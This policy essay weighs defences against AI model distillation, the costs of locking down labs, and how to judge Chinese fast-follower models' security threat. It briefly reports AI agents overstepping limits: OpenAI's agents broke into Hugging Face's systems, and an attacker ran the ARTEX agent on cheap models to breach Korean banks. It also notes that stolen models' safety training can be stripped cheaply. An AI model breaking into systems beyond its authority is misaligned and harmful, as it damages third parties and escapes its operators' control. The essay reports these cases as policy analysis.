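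Supporters of stronger defences reply that the defences needn't be perfect. They argue that if copying becomes slow and expensive enough, fewer companies will do it and those that do will gain less. George Whitesides, a co-sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, said every month of delay is "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs", according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

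The argument about expense is the weaker of the two. Anthropic has charged $15 per million tokens for the output of its mid-range models, so 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million. Even if bans and false identities raised that tenfold, $15 million would be a small part of the hundreds of millions needed to build a leading model from scratch. Pat Harrigan, the bill's other sponsor, thinks rivals can follow for 5 to 10% of what American companies spend. If he is roughly right, a lab would be willing to pay much more than $15 million to keep copying.

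A limit on quantity could matter more. Cutting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90%, the low end of the reduction Anthropic claims for its new defences, would leave about 15 million. That is nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies it accused in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, which would force a lab to choose its questions carefully. These percentages can only cover harvesting that Anthropic can detect or estimate. A campaign successfully disguised as normal use would make the defences appear more effective than they are.

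The argument about delay holds up better. A lab that has to wait three months for answers to turn up in purchased logs or another company's open model is learning from a teacher that is three months out of date. At the usual rate of progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index, that teacher would be about 3.5 points weaker than the newest American model. The student might lose less than that, because it also learns from its own attempts and may not have caught up with the older teacher anyway. But the gap between the best Chinese and American models has been five to eight points this year, so even half of the 3.5 points would be worth having, and American labs can get it without catching every copier.

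## What would a lockdown cost?

Efforts to stop copying mostly burden customers, who face identity checks and mistaken bans, while a lockdown would mainly burden the labs' own staff. It would slow their work and might force some of them out. The public would also know less about what the labs were building.

### How much slower would research get?

AI researchers usually test an idea on a small model, look at what went wrong, change something and try again. If every round needs approval, even short waits add up.

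Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a burden that grows with each of RAND's five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets. The lowest two levels are ordinary good practice and hardly slow anyone down. At the third, researchers can't work on their own devices, and the lab controls what they copy and paste. At the fourth, they can't use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers, and the lab reviews what they publish and restricts where they travel. At the fifth, they might have to live on site, and the lab would make no exceptions to the rules even during a breakdown.

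Compartments probably do the most damage to the research itself. A compartment is a body of work that only listed people may see, and at the top level nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging because AI researchers often need to combine findings from several areas. A reinforcement learning researcher might never hear that the pretraining team had tried the same idea and failed, and could waste a month and a lot of computing power repeating it.

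Isolation would also disrupt training across several sites, which normally send each other their changes to the weights over fast cables. The SL5 draft would move large transfers onto disks. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that sites could exchange their changes once a day, though each site would then work without the others' latest results between exchanges.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the total slowdown. Aschenbrenner's 10% was an assumption. RAND's workshop wasn't well placed to produce a better figure, since only one of the twenty specialists was listed as an expert in AI research. The specialists mostly agreed that stopping a capable state requires strong security and that such security is very expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets are worth the expense.

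How much a lockdown would slow a lab depends heavily on how much of the lab the rules cover. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose the affected work takes 50% longer. If that is a tenth of the lab's work, the whole takes 5% longer, and the lab loses a little over half a month of progress a year. If it is 60% of the work, the whole takes 30% longer, and the lab loses nearly three months a year. Two years of that would use up most of the present American lead, unless China slowed down too.

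The lower figure is more realistic if a lab protects only its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect broader restrictions on daily work if the lab protects its secrets too. Losing three months a year to protect those secrets would make sense only if the lab would otherwise leak more than three months' worth of useful methods. The public record shows no sign of theft on that scale, though some of it would probably go unreported.

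If all American labs adopted the same rules, none would lose customers to a less careful American rival. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that reaching SL5 while staying productive would take "unprecedented coordination" among labs, data-centre companies and governments. Losing researchers who dislike working under such restrictions may also matter less as AI models take over more of the research.

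### Who works at the labs?

A lockdown would make people more likely to resign. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work for a startup instead. A citizenship rule would also remove people who wanted to stay.

Roughly 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or had studied abroad, according to a Georgetown University estimate cited by Just Security. About 35% of researchers at American AI institutions are Chinese, as is half the staff of Meta's Superintelligence Lab, according to figures from The Economist cited in VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. About 15% of the team behind OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Chinese degree.

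These figures are based on where people studied, not on their citizenship. They may include a Tsinghua University graduate who has been American for 20 years and leave out a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio. The labs don't publish the nationalities of their staff, so outsiders can't say exactly how many people a ban would remove.

A larger study gives a rough upper limit on the share of US-based AI researchers who took their first degree in China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, examined 10,280 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) reports that 57% of them took their first degree in China, and that 69% of that group now work there. Since 34% of the whole sample works in the United States, the China-educated researchers would make up only about half of the US group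 even if all those outside China worked in America. Just Security cites an older claim that 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions, which is impossible to reconcile with these numbers.

In June 2026 the United States briefly restricted access to two AI models by nationality. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security reports that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff at American labs from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

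A rule requiring government clearances would have a similar effect, because the United States normally gives them only to citizens. Even citizens can wait months or years for a background check.

Researchers excluded by such a rule would continue their work elsewhere. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, though it attracts few foreigners. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had gone the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). This exchange strongly favours the United States, and a ban would give up much of that benefit.

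The flow of talent may already be changing direction. In the Carnegie sample, the share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The Carnegie researchers think better jobs in China and American barriers to entry are probably both responsible.

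The classic warning is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government revoked his security clearance over alleged Communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

Supporters of a ban can reply that China no longer needs returning experts as it did in 1955. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a study from Stanford and its Hoover Institution, which found that China now produces frontier researchers who never studied or worked abroad. That weakens the argument that expelled researchers would transform Chinese AI. But it also means keeping Chinese researchers out of American labs can't stop China from building good models, and the labs would still lose those researchers' work.

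### The China Initiative

The nearest precedent for hunting Chinese spies among researchers is the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. It had some success against actual spies. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft-engine technology.

The initiative's record with academics was much worse. Prosecutors brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, most of which ended in not-guilty verdicts or hung juries, according to Physics World. Several were about whether a professor had properly disclosed work in China and involved no stolen secrets. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job over such a case. The jury couldn't agree, and a judge then acquitted him. The department ended the initiative in early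 2022, saying it had created a perception that the government treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

The number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, according to the Institute for China-America Studies. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that departures increased by 75% after the China Initiative began in 2018, and that two thirds of those who left went to China. Departures were already rising before then, and the pandemic also disrupted careers, so the initiative can't have caused the whole increase.

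In a survey of more than 1,300 academics of Chinese descent, 61% had considered leaving the United States and 45% were avoiding federal grants. Fewer will probably leave than considered it, and most China-born scientists still intended to stay. Avoiding grants is more worrying because it changes what people work on even if they never leave.

The initiative may have discouraged newcomers too. Ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, according to an economic analysis described in Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries’ science, analysis finds*. Ethnically Chinese scientists already in the country lost an estimated 2–6% of their output. China also lost, as Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans had a 13% larger drop in yearly citations than those who had worked with Europeans.

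Suspicion can also make it harder to catch spies. When members of Congress tried to revive the initiative in 2024, the Biden administration objected partly because victims and witnesses might stop cooperating with the Justice Department, according to Asia Times. A Chinese engineer who is asked for secrets is less likely to report it if she expects to become the suspect.

It is too early to say whether AI labs would see a similar exodus. No researcher is publicly known to have left a frontier lab because colleagues suspected them of spying for China. The closest case is Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic in 2025 for another American lab, Google DeepMind. He wrote that his objection to Anthropic's anti-China statements was about 40% of his reason for leaving.

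### Can vetting ignore where people come from?

Defenders of lockdown say they want to vet people by what they do and what they can access. Just Security points out that American defence companies have worked this way for decades. Under one set of weapons-export rules, nationality alone doesn't rule someone out. The employer looks for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, or continuing contact with their citizens or agents. Most lab employees would need only a basic check. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would face a closer one, and the few who could move the weights the strictest.

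Checks on conduct would have helped in the cases that have become public. Comparing Linwei Ding's badge records with his laptop's location would have exposed him regardless of his nationality. In October 2026 police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, for allegedly hiding a recorder behind a conference-room television. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes him as a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States, so a ban on Chinese nationals would not have covered him.

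In January 2026, eleven US senators asked the Energy Department to bar Chinese citizens from its national laboratories. They argued that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services and that Beijing intimidates people abroad, so even an honest employee could come under pressure. The laboratories had cleared about 3,200 Chinese nationals in a single year, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, and the senators doubted that anyone could vet so many people properly.

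Coercion is a real danger, but citizenship is a crude measure of it. A naturalised American whose parents live in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose family has moved to California. A lab could ask about family and offer help to anyone who comes under pressure.

Vetting by conduct isn't neutral either, because "continuing contact" with Chinese citizens describes nearly everyone with relatives in China. Beaghley, Paige and colleagues (2023) note in *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* that clearance investigators may know or infer an applicant's ethnicity, which leaves room for bias. Export law still treats Chinese nationals differently, requiring individual licences for some controlled technology, and the weapons rules deny them licences as a matter of policy. Just Security expects that labs would have to exclude some of them from tasks such as testing whether a model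 can help design weapons.

That is a much smaller loss than excluding them from the company. But the lab must know exactly which jobs are sensitive, and that is easier when it is protecting weights than when it is protecting ideas that staff discuss over lunch.

### What would outsiders no longer know?

Safety research depends partly on people who don't work for the labs. They find faults that employees missed and can publish bad news without risking their jobs. If a model were on an isolated network, they couldn't query it from their own offices. The SL5 draft lets people without the highest clearance into protected rooms if a cleared employee escorts them and the lab logs everything they do. That could work for a few outside auditors, but not for hundreds of university researchers.

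Secrecy would also stop some safety methods from spreading. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RAND's example of a secret worth protecting, came partly from research on making AI do what people want. If its inventors had kept it secret, other companies' models would probably have behaved worse for longer.

A lockdown would make it harder for employees to report problems. RAND's second security level includes protection for whistleblowers, which is ethical and also improves security, because an employee who can talk to a trusted official has less reason to call a newspaper. But the fourth level includes canary traps, in which the lab gives people slightly different false information and sees which version leaks. These traps can catch a whistleblower as easily as a spy. If the lab also divides work into compartments, an employee who sees only part of a project may not realise that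 anything is wrong. If the government classified the work, telling the public could also become a crime.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A secret project might have tried to hide such an accident, and other labs would have learned nothing from it.

A government-run project would go furthest. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by Gladstone AI on how such a project might work, concedes that superintelligence would concentrate power "in unprecedented ways" and that existing checks and balances weren't designed for it. Today, if an official wants an AI company to do something improper, its executives may refuse, and its staff can resign and join a competitor. With a single project, the government would own the most capable system and decide who could inspect it. If the system could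 do the work of thousands of officials or analysts, a leader would also need fewer people's cooperation to abuse power.

Private labs concentrate power too, in unelected executives. Congress already oversees secret programmes through committees with access to classified material, and it could oversee secret AI work the same way. But committee members can't tell voters what they learn, and few of them could judge an AI experiment without expert staff. These problems are good reasons to settle oversight before creating a government project, but weaker reasons to oppose tighter security at private labs.

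Supporters of lockdown reply, with good reason, that an insecure lab can't be a safe one, because a thief can remove a model's safety training. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's latest open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Outside research on making models refuse harmful requests does little against a thief who can remove the refusals that cheaply.

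Free models also limit what security can achieve, because a criminal who can download a capable model has no reason to steal one unless the stolen model is much better. Strict protection is therefore most useful for models well ahead of any public one, such as Mythos Preview when Anthropic first withheld it. Those models also most need outside testing, so a lab that strictly protects one should still give a few independent testers access.

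### What would China do?

China is already restricting its own researchers. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. According to InfoCom, Beijing has since adopted rules that allow exit bans lasting months or years for citizens who break export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security.

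Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The House committees mention this as a danger to American companies that depend on those models. It would also make Chinese progress harder for American security officials to measure, because their best tests use models that anyone can download. Without those, they would have to rely more on spying and on Chinese companies' claims.

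Chinese countermeasures could include limits on rare-earth exports, but a longer-lasting response would be to depend less on America. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American restrictions turn a technical dispute into a security matter and will push Chinese developers towards more fundamental innovation. It also concedes that the restrictions could leave them short of good machine-written training data and raise the cost of the later stages of training. Because the paper is critical of the policy, this concession is fairly good evidence that the restrictions would hurt Chinese developers at first.

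Secrecy on both sides would make an agreement on dangerous AI harder to reach. If the two governments agreed not to train models beyond a certain size, each would want to check that the other was complying but would be reluctant to admit inspectors to buildings designed to keep foreigners out. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to limit their missiles while keeping the designs secret, but satellites could count missile silos. Satellites can also spot a large data centre, but they can't show what it is training. Travel bans add to the difficulty by preventing scientists from meeting to discuss accidents or work out what inspectors should measure.

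Good security could make it easier for two governments to trust an agreement to hold back dangerous models. Each would want to know that nobody could steal the other's copy and use it anyway. They could guard the model weights and still publish reports on accidents and safety tests, which would be of little use to a thief.

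## When is a fast follower a security threat?

Lockdown and sanctions are expensive, so governments need to know which rivals justify them. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability soon after the first developer does, by whatever means. Nearly every serious AI company fits that definition, and many are ordinary competitors.

### The case against alarm

AI companies often catch up with one another. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it was too good at hacking. Soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the British government's simulated cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI probably caught up because both companies were working on the same problems with similar methods.

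Chinese labs can catch up in the same way, so speed is weak evidence of theft. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest lab with good engineers closes a gap within six months 60% of the time, and a lab with stolen material 80% of the time. Someone who was 30% sure of theft beforehand should be only 36% sure after seeing the lab catch up. Very fast following can even count against copying. Axios reported that the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, but K3 came out so soon after Fable 5 that Moonshot had little time to train on Fable 5's answers.

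China may also have a goal other than AGI. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argued that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government services, so the industry concentrates on cheap models, wide adoption and robots. The industry's spending fits this account. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or $18 billion a year, while the four biggest American cloud companies planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026. Lohn also thinks China has a different goal, which is to get free models that are good enough for most purposes to as many users as possible.

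This argument is stronger on what Beijing wants than on what Chinese models can do. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. A model built to write software cheaply can also write malicious software.

Much of the harm that American labs complain about is lost sales. In August 2026, 60% of American traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different companies' models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, took these figures from the House committees' November report, which he found "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks. He thinks the bigger danger is that American labs lose the market to cheap models that are good enough.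 Lost sales could eventually hurt security too, if the labs could no longer pay for research, but catching spies wouldn't fix that problem. Uren wants the government to help create a competitive American open-weight model.

Trailing the leader by less than half a year is too broad a test for a security threat, because Google and OpenAI would regularly meet it. Officials need a narrower test to decide where to act, since investigators can't pursue everyone, and Lohn says the agency that tracks smuggled chips is already short of money.

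### What Chinese military researchers have copied

Some followers deserve special attention, and links to the Chinese military are a better reason for it than speed. The most detailed public evidence that military researchers use American models comes from their own papers. Cheung (2026) reviewed these papers in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. Jamestown shared its collection with Reuters, which checked the papers and found about two dozen more cases. The two accounts overlap so much that they are effectively one investigation.

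In a 2025 paper, researchers in a Chinese military unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a smaller model on the summaries so that they could process sensitive code without sending it outside the military's networks. Reuters says the unit specialises in intelligence and cyberwarfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to write training examples for a system that monitors social media.

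Reuters also describes uses that are much closer to combat. The National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could use it for navigation and targeting when communications fail. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on small battlefield computers in simulated operations at sea. But Reuters doesn't name an American teacher model for either project, and both may have used distillation in its original sense, to compress a network the researchers already had. The clearest cases of copying from American companies are therefore the ones further from combat.

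Some of Cheung's stronger claims don't match his sources. He describes a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to avoid detection in "distillation attacks". The paper he cites is about hiding a backdoor in federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. This is a different problem from copying Claude or ChatGPT. Several of his footnotes also seem to be in the wrong order. For example, the footnote for a claim about removing watermarks cites a paper on classifying text.

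Cheung himself calls the role of distillation in Chinese AI "not decisive". He also reasonably warns that papers appear a year or two after the work, so they show only the minimum the military can do today. But a military lab can now download a capable Chinese model and use it as the teacher instead of an American one, so closing its American accounts would achieve less than it would have in 2023.

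### Zhipu's hacking model

The strongest example in the House report is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from August 2026. An unnamed American developer rated it equal to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, which are attacks that turn a software flaw into control of a system. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites a finding by NIST, CAISI's parent body, that GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

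Zhipu's own results are less favorable to GLM-5.3. They compare it with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen described these results as unverified.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
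| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 could be far behind Mythos 5 and still match Mythos Preview, so these results don't contradict the committee. They do weaken its conclusion that the assumption of a six-month Chinese lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity, because the American lead is short but hasn't suddenly collapsed. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. CAISI (2026) found the same interval for the previous version, GLM-5.2, which in June had cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones.

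Four months may still be too little time for defenders. Lohn points out that software fixes are easier to write than to install, because some systems can't easily restart and fixes occasionally crash them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe worries more about a slightly weaker model that anyone can run in private than about a stronger one behind a company's controls. He expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

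eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. Anthropic says another American lab's model solved many of the hacking exercises first. Who is right matters a great deal for sanctions, but a hospital would suffer the same harm either way if someone used GLM-5.3 to break into its network.

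### The Korean bank break-ins

The committee also calls South Korea "an early warning". In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into the systems of seven financial firms and exposed information on more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The attacker targeted less protected systems that employees, contractors and loan agents used, and apparently didn't try to enter the banks' core networks directly.

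The American security firm CrowdStrike reported which AI models were used after finding records of the attacker's AI sessions in files left open on the internet. The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that automates break-ins, and ran it mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 for other work through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026). In one session, the attacker asked for a résumé presenting the campaign's results.

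CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, but it didn't name a group or government, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Logpresso, a Seoul security firm, later found a possible link to a Chinese group that floods websites with traffic for paying clients. Logpresso said the linked accounts didn't prove who carried out the hacks, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*.

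The break-ins show an attacker can do real damage with a cheap Chinese model. They provide much less evidence about copying or the Chinese state. ARTEX can also run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Grok is American. The attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so the attack may not have depended on downloadable weights either. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, warned against assuming China was responsible. He noted that some Chinese models have weak safeguards and that anyone can download and modify them.

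In April, Lohn called the risk of AI greatly improving China's hacking "more hypothetical than realized". The Korean case doesn't settle whether that risk has been realized, because the attacker appears to be a criminal. Lohn's example of a Chinese attacker using AI against real targets involved Anthropic's models.

### Kimi K3 and the missing safeguards

American officials accused Moonshot of large-scale copying, yet its model Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models in hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The tests used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need around 20 hours to attack. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

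One success in ten is still worrying, because an attacker can try many companies. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to establish the rate, which could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-run company. The institutes called their results preliminary.

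The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This would make sense if Moonshot trained K3 mainly on Claude's answers. Anthropic puts cybersecurity safeguards on the Fable models it sells to the public and gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos, and Moonshot can't collect answers that Claude refuses to give. But Moonshot may also have put little effort into training K3 to hack.

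Many officials have the opposite worry, that copied capabilities come without the original safeguards. When the House committees began their investigation, they warned that Chinese companies could be repackaging American capabilities "without the same safety protections", according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Anthropic gave Reuters a similar warning.

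In the tests, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to compare the models' full abilities, but an ordinary customer can't do that. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

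This problem comes mainly from publishing a model's weights rather than from copying, since anyone who runs the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. A lab that invented every method itself would create the same danger by publishing the weights of an equally capable model. Anthropic found that open-weight models performed worse than the best closed ones on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, but were often still capable enough to cause concern. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the result doesn't depend on how developers trained the open models.

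### Four questions to ask about a follower

People who argue about fast followers often treat four questions as one: how the developer got the capability, what the model can do, who controls it, and who comes to depend on it. The answers differ a lot among three companies that have all followed others.

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did it get the capability? | Much original research; also accused of large-scale copying | Some original research; accused of copying Claude, and denies that K3 came from distillation | Elon Musk admitted that it trained on OpenAI's outputs |
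| What can the model do? | Ran most of the Korean break-ins | Strong at programming and office work, weaker at hacking | Helped with the Korean break-ins |
| Who controls it? | A company under Chinese law, and anyone who downloads the weights | A company under Chinese law, and anyone who downloads the weights | An American company that can close accounts |
| Who depends on it? | Developers in many countries, and some Chinese military suppliers | Mostly commercial users, such as Cursor | Its own customers, and Cursor for its next model |

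DeepSeek is the most worrying of the three, mainly because of who uses its models. Reuters (2025) found DeepSeek in Chinese military tenders, patents and vehicles. A tender shows what an army wants, but it may never lead to a working system. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had supplied the AI-powered robot dogs the Chinese military requested in November 2024. Still, the military can use DeepSeek's models whether or not the company copied anything. Cutting DeepSeek off from Claude might make its next model worse, but the military could keep using the current one.

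There is considerable evidence of copying by Moonshot, but the known uses of its models are mostly commercial, so dependence on them is the bigger concern. The House committees compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. American networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees say new licences already require some large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate terms.

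The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded Kimi can keep running it if Beijing restricts later versions, and the committees say that replacing a model can take months, compared with years for the telecoms equipment. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, fears that Chinese AI companies could hand Americans' data to their government. That is a good reason to avoid Moonshot's own service, but a company that runs Kimi on isolated machines doesn't send Moonshot its data.

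Hidden faults are harder to rule out. Lohn mentions CrowdStrike's finding that a DeepSeek model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uighurs. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution with American models too.

xAI copied an American rival, and its model took part in the Korean break-ins, but nobody seriously proposes treating the company as a foreign threat. American courts and regulators can reach it, and it can cut off a customer who misuses Grok. That is a legitimate reason to treat it differently from DeepSeek, though it has nothing to do with which company copied more.

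Whether a model was copied does not determine whether it is dangerous. Anthropic had no better hacking model to copy when it made Mythos Preview, yet it considered the result too dangerous for general release. The small Llama model that learned school arithmetic from commercial models' answers was distilled, but it poses no security threat.

### Matching the response to the danger

Using fake accounts or breaking contracts to build a model can justify penalties even if the model is harmless, just as fraud is wrong even when the fraudster spends the money on something innocent. But officials shouldn't present these penalties as a defence against hackers, who can use any sufficiently capable model.

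Models with dangerous abilities should be tested, preferably before release, no matter who built them. The case for acting early is strongest here because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their best hacking models. Two weeks is better than nothing, but few companies can fix all their software that quickly.

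Defenders also need good models. Saxe complains that officials kept Mythos from defenders just as GLM-5.2 became available to attackers. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, The Decoder reported. A general ban on such models would take a useful tool from defenders who obeyed it, while criminals could keep their copies.

If officials are worried about who controls a model, they can concentrate on the military and its suppliers. Chan supports limits on advanced chips and strict controls on exports to organisations linked to the Chinese military, but he warns that export controls encourage China to replace American technology. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but in 2025 Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips.

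Dependence matters most where a failure or hidden fault would do serious harm. Even the chairmen of the House investigation have asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", in a letter to DoorDash that the House Homeland Security Committee published. By that standard, a Chinese model that helps run a power grid needs much closer scrutiny than one that estimates food delivery times.
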